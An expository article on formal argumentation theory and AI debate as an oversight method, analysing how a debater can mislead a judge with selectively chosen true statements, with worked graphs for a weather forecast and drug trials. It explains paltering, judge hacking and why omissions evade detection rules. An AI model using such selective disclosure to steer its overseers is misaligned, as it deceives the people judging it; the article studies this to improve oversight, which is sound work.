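# Formal argumentation theory and misleading-but-true arguments in AI debate

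## AI debate, misleading true arguments and argument graphs

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their overseers to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides who has won. Formal argumentation theory is an older field on the border of logic and artificial intelligence. It represents arguments as points in a graph and the conflicts between them as arrows, then calculates which arguments a reasonable person could accept. The theory is relevant to a particular weakness of AI debate, which is that a debater can lead the judge to a wrong answer by presenting a misleading selection of true statements.

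### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI systems on tasks that humans can neither perform nor judge. Humans can demonstrate some tasks, which a machine can then learn by imitation. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when the robot does them well. A harder case is an answer with a flaw too subtle for a human to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticisms can also be flawed, and so can criticisms of those criticisms. In debate, two competing agents continue this chain of criticism until it reaches something that the human can decide.

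In the simplest version, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following a plainly worded instruction, such as to favour whichever agent made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, so each agent maximises its own chance of winning. The system trains by playing many such games against copies of itself. After training, the user needs only the opening answer.

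Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides at each turn, and the debate ends when one agent has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. Many relevant points never come up, including Bali's beaches and Alaska's mild summers. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that when both agents are strong, one path is good evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur who watches one game of Go between two professionals can make a fair guess at which is better.

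The case for expecting the honest player to win rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, we can hope that at equilibrium, where neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this claim as empirical and support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Suppose the judge is replaced by an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer only the questions it can compute in that time. In a two-step debate, Alice wins if she can make some statement x such that H declares her the winner whatever reply y Bob gives, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".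 With polynomially many turns, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The method depends on the fact that a wrong total must have a wrong part, whereas an argument that misleads by omission has no false statement for Bob to identify.

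The one experiment in the 2018 paper involved debaters of this kind. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two agents saw the whole image, named different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel each. They could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest agent could pick whichever pixels would fool the judge. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the agents chose the six pixels and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The judge therefore did much better with pixels chosen by two opposing agents than with random ones. The liar's wins clustered on the digits 8 and 9. For instance, it could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the agents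 could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest agent could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

For natural-language debates, Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading conduct once the other player exposes it, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. The opponent, who is as capable as the offender, therefore has to detect the misleading move. The judge still has to tell sound accusations from unsound ones, and the paper doesn't define "misleading". The paper also discusses several ways debate could fail that are relevant here. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A debate follows a single line of evidence, though many questions require weighing several. A judge who has seen Alice expose one of Bob's points as misleading may still believe another that was emotionally convincing.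 And an agent that is losing has reason to gamble on a misleading move, since only the verdict counts.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. It names obfuscated arguments, which are dishonest arguments that the opponent cannot efficiently refute, as a major obstacle. Researchers also use debate to train language models, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) lists making judges harder to exploit as future work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes "judge hacking", in which debaters might learn to exploit a human judge's prior beliefs and biases. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that agents who make only correct claims can still choose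 which ones to present, how to frame them and how to order them.

### Misleading without a false statement

Caminada gives an everyday example in *Truth, Lies and BS*. Someone who wants a friend to visit for the weekend tells him that the newspaper predicts good weather. It does, but the speaker knows that this newspaper's forecasts are notoriously unreliable and that the much more reliable television forecast is for rain all weekend. The friend concludes that it will probably be sunny.

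His inference was reasonable, because a forecast is normally a good reason to expect the weather it predicts, until one learns something that counts against it. An inference is defeasible if further true information can overturn it. In the standard example from logic, most people who are told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety can fly, then withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Caminada observes that deception by omission depends on defeasible reasoning. A hearer who lacks some information only draws fewer conclusions in classical deductive logic, but may draw wrong ones when reasoning defeasibly.

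A misleading-but-true argument contains only true statements but leads its hearer towards a false conclusion, usually because something relevant is missing. The word "false" needs some care, since the weekend could still turn out sunny. Caminada, who discusses the same ideas at greater length in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, notes that on many questions nobody has direct access to the truth, and that the practical test of a view is whether its holder knows the relevant arguments and can defend it against criticism. By that test, the friend's conclusion is wrong on Friday even if Saturday is sunny.

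On the traditional definition, as given in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. A truthful statement made in order to deceive is a "palter". In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went out with him last night. A minority of philosophers would call her answer a lie, but on the traditional definition it is only an attempt to deceive.

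Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) point out in *Paltering* that anyone can check the false sentence in a lie, whereas a palterer who is challenged can plead that the listener misunderstood. There are also many ways to palter about a given matter, but perhaps only one or a few ways to lie about it. Zeckhauser, a tournament bridge player, could say truthfully that he reached the finals of a recent world pairs championship and leave out that a tenth of the pairs did. They conjecture that palters do more harm in total than lies, though they admit that a tally would be hard to make. This matters for AI debate because the central claim of 2018 compares telling a lie with refuting one, and a palter contains no false statement to refute. The opponent has to supply the missing fact and then convince the judge that it matters.

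A speaker can make an honest error in two ways. He may say something false that he believes, in which case the argument is not true. Or he may pass on the newspaper's forecast without having heard the television's. The friend then hears the same words and draws the same wrong conclusion, but nobody has deceived him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers reserve "deceive" for intentional cases and use "mislead" for both intentional and unintentional ones. "Misleading-but-true" follows that usage and describes an argument and its effect, whoever makes it. A judge who wants to punish a debater for such an argument must also ask what the debater knew.

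Brevity is harder to distinguish from a half-truth, because every speaker leaves nearly everything out. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and no more. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) uses Grice's rule to explain what is wrong with a half-truth, which gives less than the purpose requires. In the paper's example, John hopes to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent job, but does not mention that the company is nearly bankrupt. She infers that his income is secure. By contrast, a speaker who tells the friend about the television forecast but not the newspaper also omits something about the weather, but the friend would still expect rain if he learned everything the speaker knows. The useful test is whether the hearer would reach the same conclusion if told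 the rest. A rule against all omissions would not work in a debate, because the limit on statements forces both sides to leave things out.

### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Applying that test requires a way to decide what to conclude from conflicting arguments. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, supplied the standard one, which formalises the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. In Dung's example, two people from warring countries argue. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with hers because hers does not recognise his. The second replies that his government does not recognise hers either. The first answers that hers is a terrorist government, which is meant to justify his government's refusal to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker's original argument stands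 because his last argument defeats the only objection to it.

An argumentation framework is a pair AF = (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of them. The pair (A, B) means that A attacks B, and a diagram shows it as an arrow from A to B. The framework holds no information about what an argument says or how strong it is. Three definitions lead from the arrows to a verdict:

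- A set S of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B. (Dung's own phrase is that A is "acceptable with respect to" S.)
- F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the least fixed point of F, that is, the smallest set S for which F(S) = S.

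Adding arguments to S never removes any from F(S), because S still defends everything it defended before. In a finite framework, we can therefore find the grounded extension by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, until nothing changes. The first application gives the arguments that nothing attacks, since they need no defending. The second adds the arguments that this first group defends. Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, which may be empty. In Dung's "Nixon diamond" example, one argument concludes from Nixon's being a Quaker that he is a pacifist, and the other concludes from his being a Republican that he is not. These are the only arguments and each attacks the other, so the first application of F adds nothing and the grounded extension is empty.

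Dung also defines two less cautious standards. A preferred extension is a conflict-free set that defends all its members and cannot be enlarged without losing one of these properties. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The Nixon diamond has two preferred extensions, one for each view, and both are also stable.

### The forecast as a graph

Caminada tells the forecast story in words. As a graph it needs three arguments.

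| Argument | Content | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| P | The paper says sun, so expect sun | U, T |
| U | That paper's forecasts are unreliable | none |
| T | The TV says rain, so expect rain | P |

P and T attack each other because their conclusions conflict. U attacks P because it implies that the paper's prediction is not a good reason to expect any particular weather. U is consistent with the premise that the paper predicts sun, and it does not imply that rain is coming. P does not attack U in return, since a prediction of sun is not evidence about the paper's record.

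The grounded extension takes three applications of F:

1. F(∅) = {U}. Nothing attacks U. Both P and T have attackers, and the empty set defends neither.
2. F({U}) = {U, T}. The only attacker of T is P, and U attacks P, so U defends T. P stays out, because nothing attacks U.
3. F({U, T}) = {U, T}. Nothing changes, and the procedure stops.

The grounded extension is therefore {U, T}, so we accept that the paper is unreliable, reject its forecast as a guide, and expect rain. This set is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one, so the choice of standard makes no difference here. The graph has the same shape as the one for the quarrel between the two countries, and U corresponds to the last word. Without U, P and T would be deadlocked like the two arguments about Nixon. Rejecting P means that it fails as a reason to expect sun. It does not make any sentence in P untrue, and the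 paper still predicts sun.

One further argument can undo the result. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective published 25 years after Dung's paper under the same title, shows this with a medical example. Guidelines favour one drug, while a recent trial favours another. Some experts say that the trial had too little evidence behind it. So far the graph matches the one in the forecast example, and the guidelines prevail. Then other experts say that the evidence was sufficient. The two groups' arguments attack each other, so every argument now has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty. The same would happen in the forecast example if somebody made a case for the paper's reliability that conflicted with U. In a debate, what one should accept therefore depends on which arguments the debaters put in the graph.

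The friend in Caminada's story heard only P. Can the formalism define what the speaker did to him precisely enough to distinguish it from harmless brevity? And does it help anyone detect the trick, especially a judge who sees only the arguments the debaters choose to show?

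## Formal definitions of deception by true statements

The speaker in the forecast story is dishonest without telling a lie, and Caminada uses the story to separate deception from two other kinds of dishonesty. He writes those two in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. Let utters_A(p) mean that agent A states p, and K_A(p) that A knows p. In its simplest form, a lie is

utters_A(p) ∧ K_A(¬p)

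which means that A states p while knowing it to be false. Bullshit, a term that Caminada takes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is

utters_A(p) ∧ ¬K_A(p) ∧ ¬K_A(¬p)

which means that A states p without knowing whether it is true. A liar wants the hearer to believe p in particular. A bullshitter often cares more about seeming well informed, and might do just as well by asserting the opposite.

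In Caminada's narrow sense, deception means giving someone correct information from which he will probably draw an incorrect conclusion. Caminada gives no such formula for it. His two formulas each concern a single statement and what the speaker knows about it. The speaker in the story knows that the paper predicts sun, so neither formula applies to him. A definition of what he did has to cover what he left out and how his friend reasons.

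### Missing conclusions and wrong ones

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when we add more. If a speaker passes on only some of the truths he knows, anything the hearer deduces from them also follows from the whole set, and is therefore true. The hearer will miss some conclusions, but he won't reach a false one. Caminada's kind of deception depends on defeasible reasoning being non-monotonic, so that a further fact can remove a conclusion. For example, we may conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

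The guarantee for classical logic holds only if the hearer's own beliefs are true. If the friend believed, as a strict rule, that every prediction in the paper comes true, he would deduce a false expectation from a true report. Caminada's argument is most interesting for a hearer who has no such mistaken belief and reasons sensibly from true premises, but still reaches a false conclusion.

Argumentation frameworks are non-monotonic too, because a new argument can attack an old one and remove it from the grounded extension.

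Caminada therefore restates his three classes in terms of graphs. Each agent has a framework of the arguments available to it, which determines each argument's status. A liar misreports a status, for example by declaring an argument justified when it is unjustified in his own framework. A bullshitter bases his statements on very few relevant arguments compared with the number he could have had. A deceiver gives the hearer a "carefully selected subset of arguments" so that one of the hearer's arguments will have a different status in the hearer's framework than in the deceiver's own.

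The same account makes knowledge a matter of degree. X knows more than Y about a proposition if X has all of Y's relevant arguments and more. If X and Y pooled their arguments, they would have X's graph, so X's verdict is the one both would reach after a full exchange. We can compare the hearer's present opinion with that verdict.

### Four disclosures of the forecast graph

In the forecast graph, P (the paper predicts sun) and T (the television predicts rain) attack each other, and U (the paper is unreliable) attacks P. Four selections from this graph include P. In the table, an argument is accepted if it is in the grounded extension, rejected if an accepted argument attacks it, and undecided otherwise.

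| Arguments disclosed | Grounded extension | Status of P | What the hearer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | {P} | accepted | sun |
| P, T | ∅ | undecided | nothing in particular |
| P, U | {U} | rejected | nothing in particular |
| P, U, T | {U, T} | rejected | rain |

When P stands alone, it has no attackers, so the first application of F accepts it. When the hearer has P and T, each attacks the other, so F(∅) is empty. When the hearer has P and U, U has no attackers and defeats P.

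The speaker has all three arguments and rejects P. His friend has only P and accepts it, which is deception by Caminada's definition.

The other incomplete disclosures are less harmful. A hearer who gets P and U rejects P, as the speaker does, and merely fails to conclude that it will rain. A missing conclusion is the only kind of loss that omission can cause in classical logic. If a hearer who gets P and T knew nothing about the weather before, he still has no expectation. If he had already seen the television forecast, he expected rain, and hearing about the paper makes him drop that expectation. The speaker has then led him to give up a conclusion that the speaker himself accepts, though not to adopt a false one.

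In a debate, the opponent can stop the judge from expecting sun by adding either T or U, but needs both to make the judge expect rain. The contrary evidence alone produces a deadlock, and breaking it takes an argument about the paper's record, not this weekend's weather.

### Half-truths in modal logic

Sakama and colleagues approach the same behaviour through the speaker's state of mind. Their logic adds three operators to ordinary propositional logic: B_a σ means that agent a believes σ, I_a σ that a intends σ, and C_ab σ that a communicates σ to b. They define withholding information σ as

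¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ

so that a believes σ, does not tell b, and intends b not to believe it. A job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record is an example. Sakama and colleagues follow the view that withholding is immoral when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide the information. Their logic cannot express expectations, promises or duties, so it cannot distinguish the applicant from a householder who won't tell a burglar where the valuables are. A debate would need rules about what a debater owes the judge before anyone could apply this distinction to it.

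A half-truth requires more. The formula for telling σ in order to make b believe δ is

C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b(σ ⊃ δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ

In the example of John and Mary, σ is "John has a permanent job" and δ is "John's income is secure". John tells Mary σ, believes it, and intends her to believe it. He doesn't think she already believes δ, but he thinks she takes σ to imply it. He believes δ is false, doesn't tell her so, and intends her to believe δ. Every half-truth therefore also involves withholding ¬δ, because John believes his income is insecure, keeps this to himself, and intends Mary not to believe it.

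The formula represents John's failure to announce that δ is false, but it omits the fact that the company is nearly bankrupt, and with it the counterargument that explains why Mary's inference fails. The formula also uses σ ⊃ δ, the ordinary "if ... then" of classical logic, which is false whenever σ is true and δ is false. John believes that σ is true and δ is false, so he must think that Mary already held a false belief before he spoke, whereas the victim in Caminada's account need not have held one.

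As a result, the logic cannot represent a case where a further truth undoes an inference, which Sakama and colleagues seem to have overlooked. They remark that two half-truths with the same false conclusion need not form a half-truth when combined, since each sentence might persuade the hearer by itself while the pair does not. This is true of defeasible reasoning but not of their formula. If Mary believes that one sentence implies δ, then in this logic she also believes that the sentence together with any other implies δ, and the pair also meets the remaining conditions for a half-truth.

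*The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) recounts an earlier version of the definition that came closer. In that version, the speaker expects the hearer to infer δ from σ unless the hearer already believes that δ is false. This is the only exception allowed. News that the paper is unreliable would not block the inference, because it gives no reason to believe that the weekend will be wet.

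Heidenreich surveys formal definitions of dishonesty and checks them against conditions from the philosophical literature. Under these conditions, a deceiver must believe the conclusion false, or at least not believe it true, and must have an addressee, intend to deceive, supply some evidence, and succeed. The deceiver need not say anything. For example, an estate agent can deceive a customer by dressing like an expert. None of the definitions of deception in the survey satisfies every condition, though three fail only one. The earlier definition by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig failed partly because it did not require the deception to succeed. Heidenreich thought it better suited to half-truths, and Sakama later gave it that label.

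The later paper by Sakama and colleagues separates telling a half-truth from deceiving someone with it. Whether John tells a half-truth depends only on his own beliefs and intentions. He deceives Mary if his telling it causes her to believe δ. The paper expresses causation with an extra operator but doesn't develop that operator's logic. This definition of deception meets all of Heidenreich's conditions except that it still requires a statement, which hardly matters in a debate conducted in words.

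Heidenreich also objects, more practically, that people who build software agents rarely use these modal operators. Definitions based on argument graphs are easier to apply, but Heidenreich finds them too ambiguous to check against the philosophical conditions, and notes that Caminada uses graphs without formally defining deception in terms of them. The criticism is fair, because Caminada's sentence depends heavily on "carefully selected" and "in order to", and he defines neither formally.

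Sakama and colleagues also rank the forms of dishonesty. They advise an agent never to lie, bullshit or withhold information if a half-truth will achieve the same end, because a half-truth contains only what the speaker believes. They suggest that a lawyer might willingly present only the facts that favour a client but would not lie. The ranking suits a speaker who cares about conscience and reputation, but it would suit the judge of an AI debate less well, since a debater who followed it would choose a misleading-but-true argument whenever one would work.

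### Dishonest moves and how to detect them

The definitions so far describe dishonesty from the viewpoint of the speaker or an outside observer. Sakama (2012), in *Dishonest Arguments in Debate Games*, considers two players, either of whom may use false or inaccurate arguments as a tactic, and asks how the other player can detect them. Each player has an argumentation framework as background knowledge and adds the opponent's new arguments to it (Sakama 2013, *Debate Games in Logic Programming*). This resembles AI debate, but according to Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, Sakama formalised lies and bullshit but not deception by hiding arguments, which is the kind of dishonesty that matters most here.

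*Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences* (Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito, 2019) describes a detection rule for two-player debates, apparently Sakama's, that looks for self-contradiction. Suppose a player has put forward arguments a, b, c and d, where a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks d. If we accept a and there are no other attacks, we must reject b, accept c and reject d, so a player who presents both a and d as acceptable has contradicted himself. The same contradiction arises for any two arguments joined by a chain with an odd number of attacks, and the rule flags it when every argument in the chain is the player's own.

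Arisaka and colleagues test this rule on the party game Mafia, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a killer. Their example has three players left: a killer, a detective who knows everyone's role, and an ordinary civilian who knows only her own. The rule flags the civilian as deceptive if she first guesses that the detective is the killer and then honestly changes her mind, but it misses the killer if he claims to be the detective and says nothing that conflicts with that claim. It would also miss the speaker in the forecast story, who says only P. The rule could flag him only if he asserted U or T himself.

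In Takahashi and Yokohama's model, each agent has its own framework and a prediction of the other's. An argument is dishonest if it is not accepted in the speaker's own framework, and suspicious if it is not accepted in the hearer's prediction of that framework. In their example, Alice wants Bob to apply with her to Professor Charlie's laboratory. She tells him that Charlie is generous but leaves out that he is strict, which she knows Bob dislikes. If Bob knows that Alice knows this, he can accuse her of hiding it, and she must immediately reply with an argument against the accusation.

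Bob's suspicions can be wrong. In one version of the dialogue, Alice answers that Charlie can help Bob's career despite being strict. She accepted this argument all along, so her first statement was honest by the definition, and Bob drops his suspicion. In another version, she defends herself with claims she rejects in her own framework, such as that the story about students failing is just a rumour. Bob has no answer and does not detect her dishonesty. Takahashi and Yokohama prove that an honest speaker under suspicion always has an honest excuse, provided the hearer's prediction contains only arguments the speaker really has. Dishonest speakers may also have convincing excuses, so a successful defence does not show that a speaker was honest.

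Judging arguments one at a time creates another difficulty. Suppose the friend has seen the television forecast of rain. A colleague told him that the station's computer was down and the forecast is worthless, but the friend thinks she was only guessing. The speaker tells him, truthfully, that the colleague works at the station. The friend then takes her warning seriously and stops expecting rain. The speaker knows, but does not mention, that the station has since rerun the forecast with the same result. Because the speaker accepts the one argument he gave, his move is honest by Takahashi and Yokohama's definition, yet his friend has given up a conclusion that the speaker still holds. Caminada's definition covers this case because it concerns the status of the hearer's arguments, regardless of which argument the speaker used to change that status.

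The detection method that Arisaka and colleagues propose compares what an agent has argued in public with what the detector thinks the agent believes in private. It has four steps:

1. The detector takes the graph of all public arguments and a second graph, its model of the speaker's private one. In both, it gives priority to arguments that it thinks the speaker knows to be factual, reversing attacks on them by arguments that are not.
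2. It calculates which sets of arguments are acceptable in each graph.
3. It keeps only the part of each set that concerns the speaker's new arguments.
4. It compares the results. If the public and private sets have no member in common, the verdict is "dishonest". If they match exactly and the speaker knows all the new arguments to be factual, the verdict is "honest". In every other case the verdict is a question mark.

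In the game, the killer announces that he is the detective and that the real detective is the killer. Both arguments are acceptable in the public graph, but neither is acceptable in the detective's model of the killer's private graph, because the killer knows his own role. The detective therefore reaches the verdict "dishonest" and may trust him less from then on. The civilian, who doesn't know the killer's role, cannot reach this verdict. The killer could avoid detection with a vaguer statement, such as one that only casts doubt on the detective.

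The method also works on the forecast story if the detector knows enough. Suppose a bystander has P, U and T, knows that the speaker has them too, and treats all three as factual. P is acceptable in public, but only U and T are accepted in the speaker's private graph, so the verdict is "dishonest".

The detector must already know which arguments the speaker has, which of them the speaker knows to be factual, and what standard of acceptance the speaker uses. Its model of the speaker can also contain only arguments that the detector is aware of. A judge who has heard only P cannot attribute U or T to anyone. The public and private graphs then match, and if the judge has checked that the paper predicts sun and marks P as factual, the verdict is "honest". In an AI debate, the opposing debater is better placed to apply the method, but the judge would then have to decide whether to believe its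 account of what the other side knows.

### Which graph, and whose intention?

A definition that combines these ideas compares two graphs. The disclosed graph contains the arguments the hearer has seen, and the full graph contains all the relevant arguments available. A selection of true arguments misleads if the argument or conclusion at issue has a different status in the disclosed graph than in the full graph, and this difference moves the hearer towards a false conclusion. This definition is more precise than "leaving out something important", but it depends on what we count as the full graph.

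Caminada judges deception by the speaker's own arguments, so a neighbour who has read only the paper and passes on its forecast deceives nobody, because P is acceptable in his graph too. If the full graph instead includes every argument that anyone could build from the available information, the neighbour's remark is misleading though innocent. Conversely, a speaker who wrongly thinks that a reliable paper is unreliable may cite it to deceive his friend, yet leave him with a well-founded belief. The speaker's graph is therefore relevant to whether he deserves blame, and the wider graph to whether a judge should accept the conclusion. A debate that punishes debaters as well as picking winners needs to answer both questions. But the wider graph is never finished, since a new argument for the paper's reliability could change the verdict again.

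Comparing the graphs does not require considering intention. Heidenreich includes intention among the conditions for deceiving because most authors in the survey do, but notes that the philosopher Jonathan Adler does not. A judge trying to reach the right answer has to deal with the misleading effect whether or not it was intended.

Definitions that require a particular belief miss a case relevant to AI debate. Suppose a debater has no opinion about which answer is right and selects true statements that favour whichever one it has to defend. Under the formulas, this would count as sincere communication. It is not bullshit by the modal definition, because the debater believes each statement, and it is not a half-truth, because the debater does not believe that its conclusion is false. Replacing "believes that δ is false" with "does not believe that δ is true", as Heidenreich's conditions allow,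 would cover this case. Caminada's graph definition already covers some such cases. A debater who has P and T but not U is undecided about the weather, and if it tells the judge only P, the judge accepts an argument that the debater does not.

The definition accepts a summary that reports only the television forecast, since the full graph also leads the friend to expect rain. But the friend may later see the paper. He will then have P and T without U, and will no longer know what to expect. In a debate, an honest debater can rely on the opponent to mention the paper, and so would do well to include U from the start.

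A judge who sees only the disclosed graph cannot apply the definition. Telling the judge P is a complete account if the full graph contains only P, but it is misleading if the full graph also contains U and T. The judge sees the same thing in both cases, so no calculation on the disclosed graph can distinguish them. The judge needs information from another source, such as an opponent, a search, or a list of arguments that might be missing.

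Even when the full graph is known, the definition covers only some of what a debater can do with true statements. This kind of framework can record that U attacks P, but not that U attacks the step from the paper's prediction to the weather, which requires a more detailed kind of graph. It also has only three statuses, so it ignores statements that change a judge's confidence without changing a status. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the same pattern in terms of probability, as a set of individually true items that makes a falsehood seem more probable than the truth, and finds that language models are susceptible to it.

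Emphasis and order make no difference to a Dung framework. If a debater spends ten minutes on the paper's forecast and mentions its poor record once in passing, the judge has both P and U, and the grounded extension is the same as if the debater had opened with U. A real judge may well have forgotten U by the end. Wording causes problems earlier, when someone turns the speech into a graph. Before calculating anything, that person has to decide whether "The paper has had a few bad days" discloses that its forecasts are notoriously unreliable or hides it.

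## Structured argumentation and the step that misleads

In the forecast graph, the arrow from U to P would look the same whether U denied that the paper predicts sun or claimed that the weekend will be wet. Theories of structured argumentation distinguish these cases by showing the premises and inference rules inside each argument. One such theory, ASPIC+, began in a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, explain how to build arguments from premises and rules, work out which ones attack each other, and then use Dung's theory to determine which are acceptable.

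### How ASPIC+ builds and attacks arguments

A user of ASPIC+ supplies premises and rules. Each premise is either an axiom, which nobody can attack, or an ordinary premise, which is open to challenge. A strict rule, written with →, guarantees its conclusion, as in Bachelor → ¬Married. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, only creates a presumption, as in Bird ⇒ Flies. The user can give a defeasible rule r a name, n(r), which is a formula meaning that r applies. Other arguments can then conclude ¬n(r), that r does not apply.

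The simplest argument is a single premise. Applying a rule to the conclusions of existing arguments gives a larger argument, and the result is a tree with premises at the bottom and the final conclusion at the top. One argument can attack another in three ways:

- A undermines B if A concludes the negation of one of B's ordinary premises.
- A rebuts B if A concludes the negation of something that B infers by a defeasible rule.
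- A undercuts B if A concludes ¬n(r) for some defeasible rule r that B uses.

Nobody can attack a strict step or its conclusion directly, because anyone who accepts the premises of a strict rule has to accept its conclusion. An objector must attack something earlier in the tree.

In Modgil and Prakken's example, we believe that John was in London's Holland Park this morning because we saw him there while jogging. Jan then rebuts our conclusion by telling us that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. Later we learn that the police suspect John of a robbery in the park, and that Jan is his friend. Jan therefore has a reason to lie, which undercuts the inference from his report to John's being in Amsterdam. We still accept that Jan made the report, and his motive for lying is not evidence that John was in London.

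Users can also rank arguments by strength. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if its target ranks strictly higher than the attacker, but an undercut succeeds regardless of the ranking. The successful attacks become the arrows of a Dung graph, whose grounded extension we compute as before.

### Two trials out of ten

Suppose a drug worked in trials 1 and 2 and failed in trials 3 to 10. A debater assigned to defend the answer "the drug works" truthfully reports trials 1 and 2 and omits the other eight. Let w1 and w2 mean that the drug worked in trials 1 and 2 respectively, f3 to f10 that it failed in trials 3 to 10 respectively, and e that it is effective. Let s mean that the debater picked its two trials out of the ten because they were favourable.

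| Argument | Premises and rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | w1, w2 ⇒ e (rule d1) | The drug works |
| B | s ⇒ ¬d1 | Rule d1 does not apply to these trials |
| C | w1, w2, f3, …, f10 ⇒ ¬e | The drug does not work |

An honest opponent cannot undermine the premises of A. The judge can look up both trial reports, so we can treat w1 and w2 as axioms, which by definition cannot be undermined. If we made them ordinary premises instead, the opponent would need an argument that one of the trials had failed, which an honest opponent does not have. Rule d1 is also reasonable in general, because two successful trials are normally evidence that a drug works. The opponent has to attack either the step from the trials to the conclusion that the drug works, or the conclusion itself.

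Argument B undercuts the step. To see why selection matters, suppose a trial of a useless drug has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing to succeed. If someone names two trials in advance, the chance that both appear to succeed is 1 in 400. The chance that at least two out of ten appear to succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, which is about 0.086, or 1 in 12. The same two reports are therefore much weaker evidence once the judge knows how the debater chose them.

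Arguments A and C rebut each other, because each reaches its conclusion by a defeasible rule. If neither ranks higher, they are deadlocked. The judge might prefer C for using all the evidence, but the debater could answer that trials 1 and 2 were larger or better run. If the judge then ranks A above C, A defeats C. This reply does not stop B, since an undercut doesn't depend on ranking. The debater would have to attack B itself, for instance by arguing that it picked the two largest trials without regard to their results, which denies s.

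If A and C rank equally, the arrows form the same pattern as in the forecast graph, with A, B and C replacing P, U and T. The judge therefore accepts e after hearing only A, has no view after hearing A and B, and rejects the drug after hearing all three. ASPIC+ adds the location of each attack.

An opponent who cannot prove a motive can instead undercut A with the eight failures themselves, using a rule such as f3, …, f10 ⇒ ¬d1. An opponent who knows that ten trials took place but not how the other eight turned out cannot build C, but can still question the selection. Even with all ten results, the rule in C needs a statistical justification, because eight small trials that each found no clear benefit might still show a modest one when pooled. ASPIC+ leaves the choice of rules to its user, so it cannot settle whether this rule is justified.

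### The premise nobody stated

Argument A can also be written as a deductive argument. Modgil and Prakken discuss the proposal that every defeasible step is really a deductive one with an unstated premise that things are normal. Under this proposal, A has a third premise t, that trials 1 and 2 are typical of the drug's trials, and uses the strict rule w1, w2, t → e. Since t is false, the opponent can undermine A and no longer needs the undercutter. Modgil and Prakken defend defeasible rules partly because people do reason by jumping to conclusions and arguing about them. They add that, according to some critics, the deductive translation tends to give counterintuitive results.

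The choice also affects whether we call A true. A contains only true statements if we use a defeasible rule, but the deductive version contains a false premise that the debater never stated and can deny having meant.

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Ordinary speech is full of them, because spelling everything out would be tedious. They suit a misleading debater, who does not have to vouch for a premise that the hearer supplies. The debater can also leave the conclusion unstated. When asked whether the drug works, the debater can just report that it worked in trials 1 and 2.

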